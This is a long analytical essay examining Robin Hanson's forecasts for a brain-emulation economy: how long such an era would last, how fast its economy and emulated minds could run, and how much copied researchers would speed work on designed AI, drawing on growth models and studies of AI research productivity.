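He has also continued to expect a long wait for designed AI. In September 2019 he told AI Impacts (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*, 2019) that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the risks of AI, partly because people would know more later. In The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years and offered to bet on it. An interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution compared ems with language models and discussed the prospect of full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years.

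Those timelines are much shorter than the centuries he estimated in 2016, and under the simple version of his ladder argument they cut the em era from a year or two to six months or less. If ems arrived today and designed AI were 60 to 90 years away, the argument would give four to six doublings, or four to six months. If ems took another 40 years, only 20 to 50 years of AI research would remain, and the era would last between six weeks and a little over three months. He could lengthen it by assuming that an em economy grows partly by adding more ems, or by counting the slow decline after designed AI catches up.

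His case for ems now depends more on how AI spreads through the economy. The podcast interview also covered the ideas that success at chess and routine benchmarks poorly predicts economic performance, and that automation grows steadily even while computing power grows exponentially. Earlier generations of AI fit his argument. A program that could beat any human at chess couldn't do anything else, so it threatened almost nobody's job. The argument is weaker for a system that can both write an economic briefing and correct a program.

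In the podcast interview *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), Hanson also explains that he still considers it inevitable that large software systems rot. If designed AI rots much faster than brains do, ems might outlast it on long, complicated jobs. But AI companies routinely train new models to replace old ones, and rot matters little to a company that can afford to do this every year.

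In the same interview he warned that falling populations might stall innovation, and he has elsewhere discussed a pause lasting several centuries. If such a pause began soon enough, it could delay designed AI for a very long time, but it would probably delay emulation more. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and the work needs rare laboratory skills that take years to learn. A shrinking population would struggle to sustain such a small, specialized field. Ems would also need vast numbers of advanced chips, which only a large economy can make.

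### What could put emulation first

The simplest way for emulations to still come first is for progress in designed AI to stop, either because researchers reach a technical barrier or because governments impose a moratorium. Progress would have to stop soon, well before AI could replace most workers, because employers would keep using the AI they already had.

The memo puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, against $100 billion to $200 billion for AI research and development, which is several thousand times as much. According to the memo, AI-sized budgets would make emulation arrive sooner, but anyone is unlikely to provide them in time. Small laboratories can't make good use of a sudden billion dollars, because training a specialist takes years. Partial results would also help AI builders long before anyone had an em, as *A case that whole brain emulation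 research is net harmful* argues.

A few researchers have proposed going much faster. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a discussion with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, who has also written about emulation, about one such plan. Its organiser thought the plan was "huge if true" and too little known. One obstacle they discuss is barcoding, which gives each neuron its own molecular label so that software can follow it through the brain. Good barcodes could remove much of the human labour of correcting neuron maps. But barcodes would not show how synapses change as a person learns, and most jobs require an em to learn.

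AI could also help emulation more than it helps employers. AI tends to improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as tracing neurons and speeding up simulations. If it became superb at these tasks but stayed unreliable at managing people, handling clients and running long projects, it might deliver cheap ems while humans still held most of the well-paid jobs, which ems could then take. This would require AI to remain bad at ordinary work until the laboratories finished developing ems, and distillation to cut the price of an em several hundredfold.

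## How fast an emulation economy and its minds could run

Ten doublings of the economy could take ten months or most of a century, depending on how fast it grows. How long that would feel to an em depends on how fast it thinks. Hanson expects the economy to double every month and a typical em to run at 1,000 times human speed. Recent estimates that start from today's technology put economic growth about 12 times slower and em speed about 200 times slower.

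### Workers from a factory

Today an economy can't grow very fast just by building machines, because it runs out of people to operate them. If a workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists buys ten more lathes, the new ones stand idle. An emulation economy could build both the lathes and the computers to run emulated machinists, so the workforce would grow as fast as the equipment.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), by a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes the same argument about designed AI. Binder points out that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be little use without workers. If factories could also make the workers, the economy could put far more of its output into growing.

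Let K be all the capital the economy uses, including em hardware, and let r be the amount of new capital that each unit of capital makes in a year, after repairs. If the economy reinvests everything:

dK/dt = rK

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ r ≈ 0.69 ÷ r

For the economy to double every month, r has to be about 8.3. The average piece of capital would have to produce its own value in new capital every six weeks.

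Fast thinking contributes little to this growth, and Hanson treats the opposite view as a myth in his chapter summaries. An em running at a thousand times human speed does no more work for its cost than a thousand human-speed ems, so running ems faster doesn't by itself increase output. He attributes most of the growth to factories that can make labour as fast as they make other capital, and some to stronger competition and the greater importance of computers.

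### Machine shops and bottlenecks

In a passage that Alexander quotes in *Book Review*, Hanson estimates that machine shops and factories take one to three months to make a set of machines as good, as numerous and as varied as their own. He uses this as physical evidence for monthly doubling, along with systems that engineers sketched two to three decades before his book, which might copy themselves almost completely in 6 to 12 months. From these figures he concludes that today's manufacturing technology could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months, and he thinks further innovation could speed this up.

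He also mentions 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. Such a printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took as long, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. For the rest of the book, he uses a doubling time of one month.

The machine-shop figure leaves out the equipment needed by the businesses that supply the shop's steel, electricity and electronics. Doubling the economy requires doubling the steelworks and power stations too. The designs for self-copying systems covered more of that supply chain, and they were several times slower. The printer figure has the same weakness, since the half of its parts that the printer can't make includes motors and electronics, which are much harder to make than plastic brackets.

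In a review on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He thought the printer argument had superficial appeal but ignored hundreds of bottlenecks. He wrote that zoning rules alone could stop growth this fast, and that even the most welcoming country would have plenty of regulations, especially for a technology that threatened people in power. He also argued that key natural resources and good locations would run short, and that the economy would have to wait for biological humans to do any crucial task ems were bad at.

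Caplan also objected to how Hanson weighed the evidence. He argued that almost all fantastic claims are false, so a claim like this one should start with a probability near zero. He didn't think a printer and a pattern from three past eras could raise it much. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In a follow-up on Econlib, he predicted that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month, whatever happened with AI.

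Two commenters on the follow-up thought he had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. One wrote that an em needs only hardware, electricity, a building and a network connection, and saw no reason why their supply couldn't double monthly. The other, Yudkowsky, asked which piece of infrastructure could never double in a year, however far technology advanced.

Caplan is right that Hanson gives little evidence for such a precise and extreme figure. But a list of bottlenecks doesn't show how much each would slow growth, and "never" is a strong claim to base on such a list. Since then, Binder has measured many of the physical bottlenecks.

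### Copying the whole supply chain

Binder's 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. For example, steelworks buy ore, machine makers buy steel, and mines buy machines. The method therefore includes the suppliers that Hanson's machine-shop estimate leaves out.

The calculation looks for the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together. If x is the list of each industry's yearly output, then:

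x = Ax + Dx + λBx

Ax is the output that industries use up in making other goods, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces equipment that wears out. B is the amount of equipment and buildings each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so λBx is the new capital needed to grow at rate λ. The economy grows fastest when nothing is left for consumers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum rate, and the doubling time is again 0.69 divided by that rate.

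In the model, robots and computers replace all human workers, but production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. The table shows how the results change as Binder adds costs and delays one after another. Plants are assumed to run around the clock except for realistic stoppages. The last column shows how long ten doublings would take.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
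|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months | 8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months | 9 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.70 | 12 months | 10 years |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 0.59 | 14 months | 12 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 22 years |

In 1945 the method's inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Projecting an economy that grows more than ten times as fast as today's is a much bigger extrapolation, but the tables at least describe processes that factories already run.

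These results contradict both Caplan and Hanson. If machines can do all the work, physical bottlenecks don't rule out the economy doubling in about a year, but today's methods are far too slow to double it in a month.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster the economy could grow by rearranging known methods. Without human workers, firms would no longer need most of their offices. They could build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because the economy would grow so fast that a machine designed to last 30 years would be a negligible part of it for nearly all of that time. They could also go back to older methods that used more workers and less equipment. Binder calculates that with free labour, the US economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as today's.

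Together, these changes reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder thinks methods already tried can't shorten it much further, so doubling every month would need new technology.

One reader of the third part had made a cruder estimate for a machine shop with human staff and got a doubling time of about a year, much longer than Hanson's one to three months. The reader cut this to about five weeks, mainly by assuming everything was five times smaller. Many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale, though ovens and electric motors don't. This suits Hanson's ems, since he expects a kilo-em with a physical body to be about a millimetre tall. But an engineer's estimate in a comment is weak evidence that a whole economy could shrink this way, and someone would still have to build miniature mines and chip factories.

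### What would slow an em economy

Binder's figures assume that machine labour is cheap. In the central case, an eight-chip server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the mental work of more than a hundred people. An em that needed 20,000 chips, as the 2026 memo on brain emulation estimates, would use about $1 billion of hardware at that price. If it worked nonstop at human speed for $30 an hour, it would take about 4,000 years to earn back the cost of the hardware.

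Hanson avoids this problem by starting his era when ems are already cheap. But being slightly cheaper than a human isn't enough for monthly doubling. An em earning $30 an hour could repay only about $32,000 of hardware in six weeks. Growth could therefore be much slower early in the era than later, when ems are cheaper.

Energy is the biggest physical constraint in the tables. According to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, building enough capital to quadruple the economy, which takes only two doublings, would largely exhaust the world's oil. Coal would last longer, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate. Switching to solar panels and batteries, at prices expected for 2030, would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to about 17.

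Solar power also shows why monthly doubling needs different technology. Today's panels take about a year to return the energy used to make them. An economy that ran on them couldn't double in less than about eight months, even if all their energy went into making more panels. Panels that only had to last a year could return their energy far sooner, because much of the material in today's panels is there to help them survive decades outdoors.

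Ten doublings would multiply output by 1,024, and if energy use grew in proportion, humanity's roughly 20 terawatts would become about 20,000. To supply that much power, solar panels that turned a fifth of sunlight into electricity would have to cover roughly the entire planet, oceans included. Hanson expects ems to run on hardware that uses far less energy than a human brain at the same speed, which would help a great deal. But he also expects em growth to depend more on adding inputs than today's growth does. Unless energy use per unit of output fell steeply, the last few doublings would take longer than the first.

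Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two or three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much, but Binder finds that this would barely change the growth rate. If all mining, including oil and gas, needed 20 times as much capital, the doubling time would rise to about four years.

Construction is a greater obstacle to monthly doubling. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock might build one in three to six months. Because builders use some materials near the end, materials would be tied up for about half that time, on average, before the factory produced anything.

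If L is the delay before new capital starts working, the growth equation becomes:

dK/dt = r × K(t − L)

λ = r × e^(−λL)

If new capital starts producing immediately, an economy that doubles every month needs capital to make its own value about 8 times a year. With a delay of one month, the economy doubles before new capital starts producing, so the requirement doubles to 17 times a year. With a delay of three months, the requirement is eight times the no-delay figure, or 67 times a year, which is once every five and a half days. Making factories more productive speeds up growth less and less once the wait for them to open takes up most of the doubling time.

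Regulation also causes delays, which makes Caplan's point about zoning stronger than it first appears. A three-month planning inquiry hardly matters in an economy that doubles every 15 years, but if the economy doubled monthly, everything else would grow eightfold before the inquiry ended. A commenter on Caplan's follow-up replied that ems would conduct their politics at em speed, so an inquiry run by kilo-ems might take two hours. That would speed up permits but not physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

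Binder doubts that regulation could stop the growth altogether, because a country that allowed it would soon be far richer than its neighbours. Even if humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do that one until production had grown 20-fold. This is a good answer to Caplan's worry about tasks that ems do badly, but only for about the first four doublings of production.

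A broader review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considers nine objections to explosive growth and finds most unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. The questions it leaves open include regulation and physical bottlenecks.

Robot output across all types now doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, which is nowhere near monthly doubling. Present supplies of high-precision gears would allow about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly 30 times current output. Humanoid output could therefore double nearly five times before makers ran short of gears, and Epoch AI expects that limit to rise. These figures depend on human demand and human workers, so they are a better guide to where an em economy would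 start than to how fast it could grow.

### Ten doublings on the calendar

An era of ten doublings would last ten months at Hanson's rate of one doubling a month. It would last between three and seven years at the doubling time of four to eight months that Binder gets from rearranging known methods, and ten years at one doubling a year. If ems only doubled today's growth rate, which would already amaze Caplan, ten doublings would take about 75 years.

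The first doublings would probably be the slowest, because the economy would first have to change what it produces. Today it makes many consumer goods and services and relatively few of the machines that make other machines. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation and another two to double again. If the remaining eight doublings took a year each, all ten would take 14 years. Some of that early growth might come before ems did most of the work, and so before the era began.

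A slower economy lengthens the era only if designed AI still takes the same number of economic doublings to arrive. Hanson's ladder argument assumes that AI research keeps pace with the rest of the economy. But if growth were slow because power stations and factories took a long time to build, AI research might not slow down too. Designed AI could then arrive after two or three doublings instead of ten.

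### How fast an em could think

Hanson's case for fast ems rests on his estimate that an em's cost rises in proportion to its speed. An hour of em thought would then cost the same over a very wide range of speeds, and employers could choose the speed that suited the job.

Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains why an em's cost doesn't always fall in proportion to its speed. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but the same amount of memory, because her brain holds no more than his. Slowing an em down therefore saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. Hanson's middle estimate was that this happens at one ten-billionth of human speed, based on computing and storage prices at the time.

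The 2026 memo reaches a very different result because it assumes fast memory built into AI chips, which costs far more per byte than the storage in Hanson's estimate. Memory therefore already accounts for most of the cost of running an em at human speed. Slowing the em down saves nothing, and speeding it up a few times costs almost nothing because most of the processing power is idle.

But the memo also puts the maximum speed at about five times human. To follow how signals build up in a neuron, the computer updates it every 0.1 milliseconds of the em's time, or 10,000 times for each second the em experiences. Each update depends on the result of the one before, so the computer has to do them in order. The memo divides the brain's 86 billion neurons among 20,000 chips, about 4.3 million each, and requires every chip to finish an update before any starts the next.

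At human speed, each step can take 100 microseconds (millionths of a second). At N times human speed, the time available is:

time per step = 100 ÷ N microseconds

A chip needs about 11 microseconds to update its neurons. At five times human speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for handling signals at the synapses and exchanging them with other chips. At ten times human speed, a step lasts ten microseconds, which is too short to finish the updates. At 100 times, it would last one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return.

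Existing simulations are much slower. The largest one the memo cites, from 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of real time, so simulating an hour of brain activity took five days. A simulation would have to run 600 times faster to reach the memo's ceiling and 120,000 times faster to reach Hanson's typical speed, and in both cases it would need more detailed neurons.

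### Limits of physics and limits of today's chips

The 11 microseconds is a limit of today's chips, and engineers could reduce it by giving each chip fewer neurons. An em at 1,000 times human speed would have to finish each step in 0.1 microseconds, which would take about 2.2 million chips, 110 times as many. At $2 per chip per hour, that em would cost $4.4 million an hour. It would do 1,000 hours of thinking in that time, so each hour of thinking would cost $4,400, compared with $8,000 at five times human speed. This rough calculation ignores the cost of extra communication, but it supports Hanson's view that fast thinking need not cost more per thought.

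Communication is harder to speed up because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers only 30 metres in 0.1 microseconds. A computer with 2.2 million of today's chips would be far more than 30 metres across. It would also draw about 3.3 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce, if each eight-chip server used the 12 kilowatts that Binder allows.

However, chips could calculate for about ten steps before they needed data from one another, because a neuron takes around a millisecond to pass a signal to a neighbour, and signals between distant regions can take several. At 1,000 times human speed, a millisecond of the em's time lasts one microsecond, during which light travels 300 metres. Exchanging data within a microsecond is tight for today's networks but physically possible.

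At a million times human speed, an em would experience a millisecond in the time light takes to travel 30 centimetres, so its computer could be no bigger than a wardrobe and would have to get rid of an enormous amount of heat. Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human speed is much easier to defend than the top of his range.

He expects ems to run on highly parallel hardware designed for the purpose. A chip that kept each neuron's data next to the circuits that process it could avoid much of the waiting for data. Distillation might also help, because far fewer chips would need to be synchronized. The limit of five times human speed is therefore a reasonable estimate for the first ems on hardware like today's, but a poor guide to an era that might begin decades later.

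Even if hardware let ems run at 1,000 times human speed, employers might not want them to. Hanson chose that speed partly so that an em could finish a century-long career before its job changed. If the economy doubled once a year, an em could do this at only 100 times human speed. If the economy doubled every month and ems were limited to five times human speed, output would double every five months of an em's own life and grow a thousandfold in about four years of it. These ems would see their world change far faster than ours does, whereas Hanson expects typical ems to find their world fairly stable.

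The table gives the length of an era of ten doublings at both growth rates and both speeds.

| Doubling time | Objective length | Subjective length at 5 times human speed | Subjective length at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 months | about 4 years | about 830 years |
| One year | 10 years | 50 years | 10,000 years |

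## How much copied researchers would speed work on designed AI

An economy that doubles every month grows 180 times as fast as one that doubles every 15 years. If ems also made AI research 180 times faster, designed AI would still be ten doublings away in Hanson's main case, and the era would last ten months. If they made AI research 18,000 times faster, its speedup would be a hundred times the economy's, and it might finish in days. AI research could therefore speed up greatly without shortening the era much, as long as the rest of the economy sped up by a similar factor.

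Critics who expect designed AI within hours assume that many ems would work on AI research and that progress would speed up in proportion. Hanson thinks extra researchers would add much less. Economists have a standard model for this question and have recently tried to measure its parameters for software and AI.

### A model of research progress

The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

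growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of the technology, such as how much useful work AI software gets from a given amount of computing. E is research effort, and the constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort adds at any one moment. Doubling effort doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is ½, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as they accumulate. If β is above zero, a team of constant size raises A by a smaller percentage each year.

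Suppose ems raise AI research effort (E) a hundredfold relative to the economy. In this model, human-level AI arrives once E^λ, summed over time, reaches a fixed total. β affects the size of that total but not the factor by which extra effort shortens the wait. If ten months remained, proportional returns (λ = 1) would cut the wait a hundredfold, to three days, while square-root returns (λ = ½) would cut it tenfold, to one month.

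That calculation assumes research effort would otherwise have stayed level. In Hanson's scenario it grows with the economy, so it rises 1,024-fold over ten doublings and most of the research happens near the end. A hundredfold increase on the first day brings effort to a level it would have reached anyway after 6.6 doublings. It therefore saves about six months out of ten, not 99% of the time. In general:

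n = (1 ÷ λ) × log₂(1 + (2^(λN) − 1) ÷ M^λ)

N is the number of doublings the work would take if AI research grew only as fast as the economy. M is the increase in research effort relative to the economy, and n is the number of doublings the work takes with that increase. The table uses N = 10 and one doubling a month.

| Increase in AI research effort relative to the economy | Time to designed AI, proportional returns | Time to designed AI, square-root returns |
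|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 6.7 months | 6.9 months |
| 100-fold | 3.5 months | 4.1 months |
| 1,000-fold | 1 month | 2 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1 hour | 2.7 days |

Square-root returns hardly matter for a hundredfold increase in research effort, because they also reduce what later growth in effort would have added. The critics need roughly a millionfold increase, and at that scale square-root returns matter a great deal.

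But a millionfold increase is hard to achieve now that AI research is no longer a tiny field. The critics assume a million fast researchers joining a field of about a thousand people, whereas AI companies now spend $100 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development, roughly a thousandth of world output. If AI research had that share when ems arrived, a hundredfold increase in effort would use a tenth of all output. Devoting the entire economy to it would raise effort only about a thousandfold, and designed AI would still take a month or two rather than hours.

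Running researchers faster could work better than copying them. Adding researchers speeds progress less than proportionally, partly because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and a team that thinks faster duplicates no more work than before. With a fixed hardware budget, a project could run a few ems very fast instead of many slowly. The advantage disappears when the ems have to wait. An em running at 1,000 times human speed that starts a week-long experiment waits 19 years of its own time for the result, unless it pauses or slows down.

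### Hanson's evidence for weak returns

Hanson says that in some fields economists have measured, progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers than in proportion to it. He also argues that if progress were proportional, the world would be investing far too little in research, because formal researchers are a tiny share of the workforce. Countries that spent more on research should then grow much faster, but he sees only a weak relation between research spending and growth. He adds that most useful innovation happens outside formal research, where hiring more researchers would have little direct effect.

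In *The Age of Em*, Hanson supports his claim of weak returns by citing *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research* by Alston, Andersen and colleagues (2011). Alexander objected in *Book Review* that the study covers only public funding for farm research, and that private research funding usually has a much larger effect.

His objection is fair, and the study has another weakness as evidence for Hanson's claim. Its main results show how well research paid, not how progress changes with the number of researchers. Averaged across US states, a dollar of public farm research brought $21 of benefits to the state that spent it, or $32 counting benefits to other states. That is a real return of 9 or 10 percent a year. Research could pay that well whether progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers or with its square root. If anything, the result suggests that governments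 were spending too little.

The study also weakens Hanson's comparison between countries. About a third of the benefits went to other states, and research took longer to produce benefits than many earlier studies had assumed. If benefits spread between countries in the same way, a country that spends heavily on research will raise its neighbours' growth as well as its own, years later. A comparison between countries could then show little relationship between spending and growth even if research worked well.

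Hanson's point about informal innovation applies better to farms and factories than to AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. People do much of this practical work inside AI laboratories, so a laboratory could speed it up by hiring ems.

That leaves the square-root pattern as Hanson's best evidence. It is a reasonable guess about what happens when a field adds people but nothing else.

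### Measured returns in software and AI

Most studies measure the ratio r = λ ÷ β, the returns to research, rather than λ separately. This ratio is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when the total research behind it doubles.

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers test every proposed change and estimate how much each accepted change improves its play. Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent computing time and used the number of tests as a measure of research effort. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI also found values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, but each of those estimates was based on only one average growth rate and was too uncertain to rule out a value below 1.

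Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated r for AI from recent growth rates. The main measure of progress was how much less computing power models needed each year to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Combined with three estimates based on training, it implied that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. The number of staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors gives an r of 1.07. The table compares this with other central estimates, including two that Tadepalli collected.

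| Technology | Returns to research, r | Efficiency gain from doubling total research |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | about 1.2-fold |
| Chess engine | 0.83 | 1.8-fold |
| AI efficiency, pooled estimate | 1.07 | 2.1-fold |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 2.4-fold |
| Language models | 1.89 | 3.7-fold |

When AI does the research itself, a value above 1 means that progress accelerates even without more people or chips, because each improvement yields more than enough extra research to produce the next one. Progress slows down if the value is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

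Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, because even a very efficient AI has to wait for humans if it can't do every part of the research. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. The range for r alone was 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are consistent with a sharp acceleration or none.

Ems could do every mental task a human researcher can, which would remove the second obstacle from the start. But making designed AI more efficient wouldn't make ems any cheaper to run, so the feedback would begin only when designed AI could do much of the research. By then the em era may be nearly over. Until the feedback begins, the size of the em workforce matters more than whether r is just above or just below 1.

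AI research has been growing far faster than the economy, which casts doubt on the estimate from Hanson's ladder argument that the em era would last ten days if ems come five years before designed AI. At the same recent growth rate, total research would grow about 74-fold in those five years, and the extra research would equal about 85 years of work at the laboratories' present size.

Suppose ems took over that work, with AI research starting at its present size and doubling every month along with the economy. If progress were proportional to research effort, they would finish in about nine and a half months, or in three months if they also raised research effort a hundredfold on the first day. Even if designed AI were only five years away at today's pace, an em era could still last several months.

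### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas on computers. About 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and not to final training runs, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Hiring a hundred times as many researchers may therefore achieve little if they have to share the same chips. A common formula for combining the two inputs is:

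effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose both have equal weight and ems multiply L by 100 while K stays fixed. Effort rises 35-fold if σ is 2.58, tenfold if σ is 1, just under twofold if σ is ½, and not at all if σ is zero. The formula takes a simpler form when σ is 1, and the tenfold rise is the same as Hanson's square root gives.

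Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how each company's mix of staff and computing changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means researchers can easily make up for scarce computing, perhaps by designing better experiments. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, the estimate fell to about zero.

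Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. In the later estimate for OpenAI, experiments used nine times as much computing as final training. The definitions may differ, but such a wide gap makes the assumption look doubtful, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

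Other estimates fall in between. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives computing about two-thirds of the weight, which cuts the returns to extra research labour about threefold and puts them below 1. With that weight and σ equal to 1, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise effort 4.6-fold. For research in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending, and the same increase in labour would raise effort 25-fold.

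These weights are rough, but they cast doubt on the idea that AI research would speed up more than other research because it is mostly thinking. Ems might speed up other fields more, if those fields depend less on experiments. Even so, an em economy would be unusually good at supplying the computers that AI research is short of, because it would have to build vast numbers of them to run its workers.

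If that hardware doubled every month, computing for experiments could double every month too. AI research would then roughly keep pace with the economy, as Hanson's ladder assumes, even if adding researchers couldn't make up for a lack of computing at all. A project could go faster by buying hardware from other employers. It would also have to decide how much of its hardware to use for ems rather than experiments. At 20,000 chips each, a thousand em researchers would take up half the world's current stock of AI chips.

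Some experiments also take time, and more chips can shorten them only up to a point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that researchers can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. If designed AI needed ten week-long experiments in a row, developing it would take at least ten weeks. For the era of emulations to last only hours, nearly all the remaining work would have to be thinking, or experiments that finish in minutes.

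### AI systems that already do AI research

Today's AI systems are the closest thing to copied researchers available to study. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of one model, each starting with the same skills.

By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks both the eightfold and fourfold figures overstate the true gains.

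Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, worked out how much extra research eight times as much code would produce. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the other half of their work got no faster, their output would rise by the square root of 8, or about 2.8-fold. Research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a suggested exponent of 0.55 for labour:

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

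On this estimate, eight times as much code produces less than twice as much progress. In April, Anthropic similarly put the effect on its overall progress "well short of" a doubling.

The true figure could be lower if AI writes longer programs to do the same job, or if staff use it to make things they don't need. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The AI tools were much weaker then, so the trial is better evidence about how reliable surveys are than about how much today's systems help.

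AI agents do far better on research tasks with a clear score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 its best model made the program about three times faster, and by April 2026 a newer one made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open question about whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

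The agents depend more on people in everyday research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' work. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks hardest to automate, and computing power may also become a bigger constraint.

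Faster work may not mean faster progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that AI has to do more of the research just to maintain the current pace. This follows from the model if ideas become harder to find, because the same growth then takes more and more research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI's help is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They estimate that the returns to research are about 1, which means each extra point on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The best models gained 16 points from early 2025 to mid-2026. Even if research output rose fourfold over that period, the increase was only about 9% a point. They conclude that progress wasn't yet sustaining itself, although the feedback appeared to be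 getting stronger.

Ems would differ from these systems most in their judgement. Anthropic still finds large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals, whereas a copied scientist would have the original's sense of which experiments were worth running, which could save a lot of computing. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of AI's experimental judgement, treats better judgement as a way to get more progress from the same number of experiments. In its model of a fully automated laboratory, better judgement can make progress self-sustaining even if the returns to it are fairly modest. An em project could copy its best experimenter many times, though the copies might share the same blind spots.

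Ems compare less favourably with AI agents on cost. Laboratories can afford to let AI agents try many ideas that fail, but the first ems could cost thousands of times as much for the same work. Improvements to AI also make the agents better researchers, while ems would benefit only by using the improved AI as a tool. Once AI no longer needs human judgement to do AI research, designed AI may arrive so soon that ems have little time to contribute.

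### Which values fit which forecast

The table shows what each forecast needs, assuming that ems arrive when designed AI is ten doublings away and that the economy doubles monthly.

| Forecast | AI research effort relative to the economy | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Up about a millionfold | Nearly proportional returns and almost no waiting for experiments |
| One to four months | Up 100-fold to 1,000-fold | Square-root returns or better, with enough computing for experiments |
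| Ten months to two years | Little or no increase | AI research keeps in step, or growth comes partly from making more ems |
| Many years | Unchanged or lower | Slow economic growth, or ems that keep many jobs after designed AI catches up |

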